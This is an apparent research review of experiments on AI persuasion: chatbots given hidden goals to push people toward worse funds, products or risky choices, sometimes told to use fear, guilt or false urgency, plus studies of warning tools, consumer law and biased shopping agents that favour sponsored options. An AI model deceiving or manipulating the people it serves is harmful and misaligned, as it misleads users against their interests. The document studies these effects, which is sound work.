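The e-book experiment can't show that anyone made a bad choice, because nobody can say which novel a reader should have picked. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) solved this problem with a dominated option. Participants decided how much to invest in a savings plan each period, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One fund charged more for each purchase, and the other took a larger share of the final value.

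Suppose one fund charges $2 per purchase and 10% at the end, and the other charges $5 and 4%. (These are not the experiment's figures.) If the index doesn't move, someone who invests $100 is left with

first fund: ($100 − $2) × 0.90 = $88.20

second fund: ($100 − $5) × 0.96 = $91.20

If the index doubles, both amounts double, so the second fund is better whatever happens to the market. Someone who invests only $30 should choose the first fund, which leaves her with $25.20 instead of $24. One fund is worse for almost any amount, even though the choice between the two fees looks like a matter of taste.

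Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini that was instructed to promote one of the funds. When it promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose that fund was 23.6 percentage points higher than among people without advice. When it promoted the worse fund, the share who chose the better one was 29.3 points lower than among people without advice. Participants had real money at stake, and anyone can check by arithmetic which fund was better.

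Telling participants that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no detectable difference. The bank's chatbot was more persuasive than other participants who earned a commission for promoting a fund. When both promoted the worse fund, the share of people led away from the better one was 13.6 percentage points higher with the chatbot. People who said they worked as financial advisers came closer to matching the chatbot but were still less persuasive.

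It is less clear why the chatbot did better. It wrote longer messages, but its arguments were much like those of the human advisers. Greubel and colleagues suggest that it argued more persuasively, because its transcripts got higher ratings for persuasiveness. But those ratings came from GPT-5 mini, the same model that gave the advice, and a model may well give higher ratings to text in its own style.

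### Google DeepMind's nine studies

The largest set of experiments on manipulation comes from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

A third of participants read one-sided information cards. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting a risky fund, but was told not to deceive anyone. The rest talked to a model that had the same kind of goal and was explicitly told to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

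In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one, then did so again after the cards or the conversation. Next they received a small bonus, which they could keep or invest in the mix they had just chosen. The percentages below come from the participant counts that Akbulut and colleagues report:

| Finance studies | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
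|---|---|---|---|
| Put much more into the fund they already favoured | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Switched to favouring the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Invested some of the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |

(The top row covers people whose first choice matched the model's goal, and the middle row covers those whose first choice went against it.)

The model had a large effect on the hypothetical money, but raised the share of people who invested some of the bonus by only 8 to 10 percentage points. This resembles the gap between hypothetical and real payments in research on anchoring, but the two outcomes here measure different things. People invested the bonus in whatever mix they had chosen, so investing it shows confidence in the plan but not agreement with the model.

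Investing the bonus wasn't necessarily harmful either. According to the American and British instructions, the bonus would double if the plan grew by more than 5%, halve if it lost more than 5%, and otherwise stay the same. The steady fund might gain about 8% in a good year and lose about 2% in a bad one. By those figures, someone who had chosen only the steady fund would either double her bonus or get it back, so persuading her to invest benefited her. The finance results are good evidence that a model can persuade people, but much weaker evidence that it can harm them.

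The model's effects were also strongest in finance. In the health studies, people chose between two invented supplements, and the model with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences (50% against 58%). Those cards looked like reviews from other users, which may have been more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a result from one country or subject may not hold elsewhere.

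### Manipulating more often without persuading more people

Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every reply in the public policy studies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency, social pressure and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when given only a goal. Yet participants' opinions and their willingness to sign a petition or donate did not detectably differ between the two groups.

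People were less likely to change their views in the direction the model argued for when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed an outside group or raised doubts about the media and other institutions. These correlations don't show that appeals to fear and guilt backfire, because the model may have used them when someone was already resisting.

The counts are uncertain because the checking model was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on hard ones. Akbulut and colleagues also counted cues only in the policy conversations, so there is no evidence on how often Gemini used them in finance, where it persuaded the most people.

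### A hidden goal with and without psychological tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether psychological tactics help a model persuade. They asked 233 people to imagine decisions such as choosing a fitness tracker within a budget. One of the four options was the best fit, and the others were a product that might not exist, one that cost too much, and one with a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a version of GPT-4o, and rated them again. Others did the same with personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

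The neutral version tried to help. A second version had a hidden goal of promoting one of the bad options, and a third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a bad option:

| Version of the model | Purchases | Personal problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

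(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the hidden goal.)

The list of tactics didn't lead more people to switch. It changed people's ratings of the purchases somewhat more, but had the opposite effect for personal problems. It may also have made the model's hidden goal easier to notice. In the purchase conversations, 29% of people who talked to the model with the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those who talked to the model with only the hidden goal.

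Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, but the version without the list of tactics was also given each participant's personality traits and instructions to consider their vulnerabilities and pick a strategy before each reply. A model's training data presumably includes many examples of flattery and false urgency, so a list of such tactics may add little to what it can already do.

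The experiment is also small, with about 40 people in each group, and the answers had no real consequences. Participants were acting out someone else's needs and choosing between unnamed, unbranded products, so they had few preferences of their own to help them resist persuasion.

### What makes a model more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with a language model that argued for one side. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, a conversation moved them about 9 points towards the model's side. The team also compared conversations with written messages from the same model, for two models, and found the conversations 41% and 52% more persuasive.

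| Change to the model | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a separate model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick the most promising one. This works like the shop that tests many web pages, except that the model predicts the results instead of measuring them. Choosing replies this way made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

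Personal information had a surprisingly small effect, given how often people worry about messages tailored to each voter. The models received people's initial opinions and the reasons for them, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. None of this added more than one point. A company with ten years of someone's purchase history might do better, but these results give little reason to assume so.

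Much of the difference in persuasiveness between models came from how many factual claims they made. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all versions tested, and 75% among models that had been through their developers' own training. Models were more persuasive when instructed to give facts than when instructed to tell stories or appeal to moral values.

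More claims also meant more errors. The newer version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the errors were probably not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

### Changing opinions and getting people to act

People can agree with a statement without acting on it, so these results may not carry over to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions and give money to the organisations behind them. In the first of two experiments, a conversation with a persuasive model raised signing by 12.8 percentage points, and people gave about 8 pence more from a bonus payment. In the second, it raised signing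 by 19.7 points.

The versions of the model that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most people to sign. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the smallest increase of the eight strategies in the second experiment. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points. Mixing all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points.

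The correlation between the two effects was close to zero, but this is weak evidence that they are unrelated, because it comes from only 15 versions of the model in one experiment and eight in the other. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, which left little variation to predict. A more useful finding is that opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while extra signatures came mostly from people who did. For a seller, too, persuading a sceptic that an expensive kettle is worth the money is a different task from getting someone who already likes it to buy today.

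A model can still have a large effect on behaviour while using facts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a model that used information about what a donation would achieve raised giving by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, nearly 15 pence more than professional fundraisers did. The information may have worked because it concerned the result of a person's own action rather than the importance of the issue. However, the model used only one strategy, so the information may not be the reason it beat the fundraisers.

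The actions in all of these experiments required little of participants, who were paid to take part. Few shoppers would volunteer for a seven-minute conversation with a salesperson, human or machine, unless they wanted advice.

### Biases or selective information

The classic biases appear in conversations with chatbots. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) used a scripted chatbot to give 1,648 people well-known decision problems, including a version of the disease problem. Both the wording and presenting one option as the existing arrangement affected people's choices. Some of these effects grew when people had to work through a complicated dialogue first. Language models could also predict some of the choices. But the chatbot was scripted only to present the problems, not to persuade anyone, so the experiment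 doesn't show that persuasive models rely on such biases.

The evidence suggests that conversational AI systems persuade mostly by presenting information selectively. Salvi and colleagues looked for eleven tactics, none of which was an anchor or a default. A few were familiar sales techniques, such as citing a book's popularity, but the strongest predictors of success were giving caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. In the political studies, models changed opinions by supplying facts that supported one side.

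The line between framing and selection is blurry. Buyers can work out the fat content of beef labeled "75% lean", but if a chatbot mentions one novel's slow start and omits another's, the reader can't infer what was left out. Suppose each of five novels has three strengths and three weaknesses. If the chatbot mentions only the strengths of the sponsored novel and only the weaknesses of the others, a reader who trusts it to be fair will sensibly choose the sponsored one, even though every statement may be true.

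She mistakes a one-sided selection for a fair one. That would be reasonable if she had no cause for suspicion, but people seem to make the same mistake even when they have one. Disclosing a financial interest didn't make the bank's chatbot less persuasive, and any effect of the "Sponsored" labels was too small to detect. Ioannidis and his colleagues similarly explained anchoring as too much trust in numbers that look informative. On this view, AI persuasion and some anchoring both work because people make too little allowance for who chose the information and why.

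This explanation is harder to apply to the two funds, because investors could see both fees and needed only some arithmetic to find the better fund. The chatbot could succeed without hiding anything, by giving them a plausible reason to stop calculating.

If selective information is the main cause, people should resist persuasion better when they know the products or can easily check them. Salvi and colleagues asked readers in the e-book experiment not to look up the books elsewhere, so the experiment probably overstates the effect on ordinary shoppers.

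## What reduces the effects: experience, warnings, law and delegated buying

Someone who knows a market well should be harder to steer than a newcomer. John List, one of the economists behind the Lyft study, tested this at a sports card show and published the results in 2003 as *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* He looked for the *endowment effect*, the tendency to value a thing more highly once one owns it. He gave each of 148 people one of two pieces of baseball memorabilia, chosen at random, and later offered to swap it for the other. About half of them should have received the piece they liked less and, without an endowment effect, accepted the swap.

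Of the dealers, 45% swapped, compared with 23% of other visitors. Frequent traders among those visitors swapped at about the same rate as dealers (47%), while only 7% of the rest did.

This comparison doesn't prove that trading experience changes behavior, because people who are less attached to their possessions may be more likely to take up trading. List later assigned extra trading experience at random, and the people who got it became more willing to swap. In another of his experiments, dealers showed no endowment effect with mugs and chocolate bars either. They had apparently learned a general habit of parting with things that didn't depend on knowing about baseball cards.

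Expertise gives much less protection against anchors. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents in Arizona inspect a house and estimate its value. The agents' information packs differed only in the listing price, which ranged from $65,900 to $83,900. Agents who saw the highest price valued the house at about $7,400 more than those who saw the lowest, or 41 cents for each extra dollar in the listing price, compared with 48 cents for business students. A listing price can be a useful clue to a house's value, but few of the agents said they had relied on it.

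The difference may be that dealers notice their mistakes more readily than estate agents do. A dealer who turns down good swaps all day ends up worse off. An estate agent whose valuation is too close to the listing price may never discover the error, because the listing price probably influences what buyers offer too.

### When a month's income depends on the answer

Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues tested whether people give biased answers because too little is at stake for them to think hard. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), they gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that usually produce biased answers, including anchoring questions. Some students earned nothing for good answers, some could earn an ordinary laboratory payment, and some could earn more than a month's income. Students offered the largest reward spent about 40% longer on the problems, but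 their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

The Nairobi result fits the finding that bonuses for accuracy barely weaken anchoring. However, the students could respond to higher stakes only by thinking harder. Someone buying a car can also look up what others paid, ask a friend or wait a week, and high stakes give her a reason to do so. Large sums may therefore protect buyers more than the Nairobi result implies, but mainly when useful information is easy to find.

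### Training people to argue with the number

The best-known technique for resisting an anchor is to *consider the opposite*, or look for reasons the number might be wrong. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer took a ten-year-old car to 60 German mechanics and dealers, mentioned a price of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, and asked what the car was worth. The two groups' estimates differed by about 1,000 marks. When the researchers first asked for reasons the suggested price might be wrong, the gap fell to about 350 marks.

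That is a large reduction, but the study was small. It was also based on selective accessibility, a theory of anchoring whose main results other teams have failed to replicate. Even if the theory is wrong, the technique could still work because an expert who has to criticise a price thinks about rust and mileage, which are better guides to the car's value than the price itself.

Training can also reduce biases for months. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported the effects of a computer game that gave players practice and feedback. A single session cut players' scores on tests of several biases, including anchoring, by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. An instructional video cut scores by about 19% both times.

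These tests resembled the training, and nobody was trying to sell the participants anything. A later field study by Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge came closer to ordinary life. Business students who had already had the training were less likely to choose a poor solution to a case study that didn't mention bias. But that study concerned *confirmation bias*, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, so it offers little evidence about prices. A shopper would also have to remember her training when she saw "You save $60", and she can't question every price in a supermarket.

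### A warning inside the conversation

A tool that comments on a conversation as it happens doesn't depend on memory. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

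Half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, which interrupted after the chatbot's third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply showed the kind of pressure, such as emotional or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the phrase and brought up an explanation of how it might influence the reader and what hidden aim it could serve.

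Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's view in the ordinary chat and 3.3 points with DISARM. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

This result is much clearer than the one for "Sponsored" labels on e-books, which may have had no effect. DISARM pointed to the exact words and explained them, whereas a label only shows that somebody has paid. But the two experiments also measured different things, since Smith and colleagues measured what people believed, and nobody bought anything. The tool reduced trust in the chatbot's intentions (an effect size of 0.84) more than it reduced intention to follow the advice (0.52). Even with the tags in view, participants did not resist in about 40% of their messages, and they challenged the chatbot's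 motives in fewer than 5%.

The main obstacle to using such a tool is detecting manipulation, which DISARM didn't have to do. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to plan its tactic before each reply, and the tags came from that plan. A real chatbot's owner would be unlikely to share such a plan. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, they agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A language model's labels scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against theirs, which is close to chance.

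Also, no group used DISARM with an honest chatbot. An unreliable detector would flag good advice too, and the experiment didn't measure how much good advice people would then reject.

### Rules that ignore the buyer's state of mind

Training and warnings leave the seller's design unchanged, but a law can forbid it. Such laws are easiest to enforce when no one has to show what a buyer was thinking. Since May 2025, the FTC's Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees has required American sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to show the total price upfront, including all mandatory fees. To establish a breach, the FTC needs little more than the advertisement and the final bill. It doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to mislead, so a page that leaves mandatory fees out of the total breaks the rule whether a manager designed it or software selected it because it sold the most tickets.

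The rule is also narrow. Sellers may still leave out government taxes, which the supermarket's customers largely ignored, and optional extras, such as the hotel's $40 parking. The rule does not cover most other goods and services.

The European Union has a comparable rule for one kind of anchor. A shop that announces a price reduction must show the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days. A seller who advertised $190 as a reduced price would have to show the $115 it charged last week. Comparisons with a manufacturer's recommended price are partly exempt, provided shoppers won't mistake that price for a former one.

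American rules on cancelling subscriptions are weaker than the FTC intended. In 2024 it adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before its main provisions took effect, because the FTC had skipped a legally required economic analysis. The court didn't decide whether the rule was a good idea, and the FTC took the first steps towards a replacement in early 2026.

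In the meantime the FTC relies on a 2010 law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which it also used against Amazon over Prime. The law requires online sellers to state the terms clearly, get the customer's informed consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges. A seller can meet all three conditions and still profit from customers who forget to cancel, because an easier cancel button doesn't help someone who isn't thinking about cancelling. A reminder before each renewal might help more.

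### What counts as manipulation under EU law

Europe's AI Act goes further by banning manipulation itself. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A regulator has to show that:

- an AI system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- these had the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
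- people made a decision they would not otherwise have made
- the decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to

The words "or the effect" matter because, according to the European Commission's guidelines, a system can use manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to. For instance, it may have learned them from its training data or because users gave it better feedback when it used them. This description would cover the simulated therapist that learned to encourage drug use in people who approved of such advice.

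Proving distortion may be easier when a company has used experiments to optimise its design. If a shop randomly shows customers two versions of a page and one sells 200 more insurance policies, its records show roughly how many people decided differently, but not why. The extra buyers may have overlooked a ticked box, or they may have understood the policy better. The legal test is whether the design impaired people's ability to decide, which sales figures can't establish.

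The requirement of significant harm is harder to meet. Paying $75 too much for a vacuum cleaner is unlikely to qualify, although the Act allows for harm that builds up over time. The Act also treats common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, as acceptable in themselves. A chatbot trained on users' reactions would count as an AI system under the Act, but software that only counts sales on 1,000 web pages may not.

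An older law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, fills part of this gap. Under it, a practice is unfair if it falls short of the care people can expect of an honest trader and is likely to make the average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. The directive doesn't require intent, significant harm or AI. Both parts of the test are open to argument, because a court has to decide what honest traders do and how attentive the average consumer is. A design that misleads one customer in twenty may not affect the average one.

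The Commission plans to tighten these rules with a Digital Fairness Act, which would cover dark patterns, addictive design, unfair personalisation and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. It scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text before the Act can become law.

### Letting an AI agent do the shopping

People might hand a purchase to an AI agent to avoid these effects, since an agent can read every price on a page and never gets tired. Agents have already traded real goods in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where Claude agents with $100 each haggled over employees' belongings and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

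Agents still make plain mistakes. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Visa found they failed nearly half of its shopping tasks, such as buying a television. They may also search too little, much as people do. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a simulated test by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, in which eight models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when their instructions were vague and each look at a product's details carried a cost.

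Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop to separate AI agents' mistakes from their biases. The shop displayed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers gave agents a general instruction to find a good product and shuffled the positions at random. In one test, the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, so choosing any other was a mistake. With a 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper listing more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o missed it 25% of the time. The newer GPT-4.1 failed about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. The agents made fewer errors when the discount was larger.

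Position had a large effect even on the newer models. We calculate from the team's estimates that, if all eight products were equally good, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose from the top row 77% of the time, GPT-4.1 74% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 59%, against 50% by chance. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the first column, and would pick the top-left product about 37% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the two middle columns. Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference, and the effect persisted when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

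### How agents respond to sales phrases

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models on pairs of products, adding a phrase such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of them. Thirty people made the same choices, 50 each. The table shows how much a phrase raised the chance of a product being chosen, in percentage points, for a selection of the models:

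| Chooser | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with the same price and rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 9.9 | not tested |

In Cherep and colleagues' study, sales phrases changed the choices of nine of the 17 models less than those of the human participants in ordinary pairs of products. This result doesn't support the study's conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension measured. The conclusion holds better for prices and ratings, but most shoppers would want an agent to strongly prefer cheaper and better-rated products.

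Some of the phrases were also good reasons to buy. The most effective was a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". When two products have the same price and rating, an expert's recommendation is a sensible way to choose between them. But the agents accepted the claim from the seller's own page without checking it.

A short instruction that the user didn't trust expert recommendations almost eliminated the phrases' effect on the agents, although a short instruction had not reduced the effect of position. When told instead that the user valued such recommendations highly, the agents followed the phrases almost every time and largely disregarded price.

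### The price of a phrase

A percentage of choices doesn't show what a phrase is worth to a seller. If an agent picks the "best seller" every time at equal prices, it might still drop it for a saving of one dollar. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, therefore raised the price of the product with the phrase until the agent chose it only half the time. The table gives the extra price at that point for matched pairs of headphones:

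| Model | "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" | Recommended by experts | Only a few left | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0% or less | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |

On a $130 pair of headphones, the first phrase was worth about $17 with GPT-4o and about $2 with Claude Sonnet. The last column shows a pure framing effect, because the rival product's description stated the same fact as one buyer in ten returning it. GPT-4o would pay 22% more for the favourable wording, while the wording made no difference to Llama. But changing a percentage to a fraction had no effect on GPT-4o, so a model's response to one frame does not reliably predict its response to another.

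The claim that stock was running out, a common human sales tactic, had almost no persuasive effect, and Claude Sonnet avoided products that carried it. However, Buecheler and colleagues tested only one sentence of this kind and used six pairs of products in each of two categories.

There is less evidence on arbitrary numbers. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) gave six small language models versions of the wheel-of-fortune question about countries in the United Nations, and higher numbers mostly raised their estimates. The models, which range from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, are too old and weak to show how a current agent would respond to an inflated list price.

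### Whether newer models do better

Newer models in these experiments were generally better at finding the cheapest of several identical products. They were also less likely to let a sales phrase override a real difference in price or rating. But when price and rating were equal, GPT-5 still chose the product with the phrase nearly as often as GPT-4o did. Most of the models in the detailed experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so these results can't show how the best agents of late 2026 behave.

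The most recent test suggests that AI shopping agents can still be misled. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026), nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of them. Only Claude Opus never bought it. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. The choice of agent may therefore matter more than the decision to use one, though the test used only one fake deal and Claude Opus could be vulnerable to others.

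It also matters whom the agent works for, because an agent that resists other people's advertising may still promote its own platform's. In the mock shop, agents avoided products with a "Sponsored" tag. But in a Princeton and University of Washington study of flight booking, where the user's interests conflicted with the platform's, 15 of 23 models favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases, according to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026).

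### What a seller could gain by testing on agents

Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite product descriptions to appeal to shopping agents, using sales data for competing products. One rewrite raised a product's market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the agent. For a product that started with an equal share among eight (12.5%), that would mean 20% to 48% more sales. Only a quarter of the rewrites produced a significant gain, but a seller can discard the others.

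Choosing among phrases can also be lucrative. Buecheler and colleagues measured nine phrases with GPT-4o, then tested the best one again. In the second test, it was worth 13.3 percentage points more of the product's price than the average of the nine.

Agents are also much easier to experiment on than people. A seller who can query the same model without limit could remove nearly all the noise that limited the gain from the best of 1,000 web pages to 5.4 points. With the same spread of effects, the best page would gain 3.24 × 2 ≈ 6.5 points. Testing on the model that customers use also avoids the gap between simulated and real people, although the customers' instructions may differ.

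Most of the gain comes at the expense of other sellers, and much of it should disappear if they all add the same phrase. The platform that ranks the products may be in a stronger position. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a market with six sellers, one platform and a biased shopping agent. The sellers and the platform used Q-learning to find what earned them the most, with no information about the agent's biases. Consumers' gains (quality minus price) were 37% lower than in a market where the platform ranked products by quality and sellers didn't manipulate their descriptions.

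In the simulation, consumers lost 27% when only the platform learned, because the platform began to rank products by what sellers paid. When only the sellers learned and the ranking still reflected quality, consumers gained almost 10%. Better products earned higher margins, so their sellers could spend more on persuasive descriptions, and the agent's bias toward such descriptions led it to good products.

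The size of the loss depends heavily on the assumptions. The shopping agent was a formula rather than a language model, and position affected its choices 8 to 10 times as much as differences in quality and price did. Its biases never changed, and its users couldn't switch to another agent. Real agents change often. For example, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row of the page to the top, which would have made a seller's payment for a place in the bottom row worthless.
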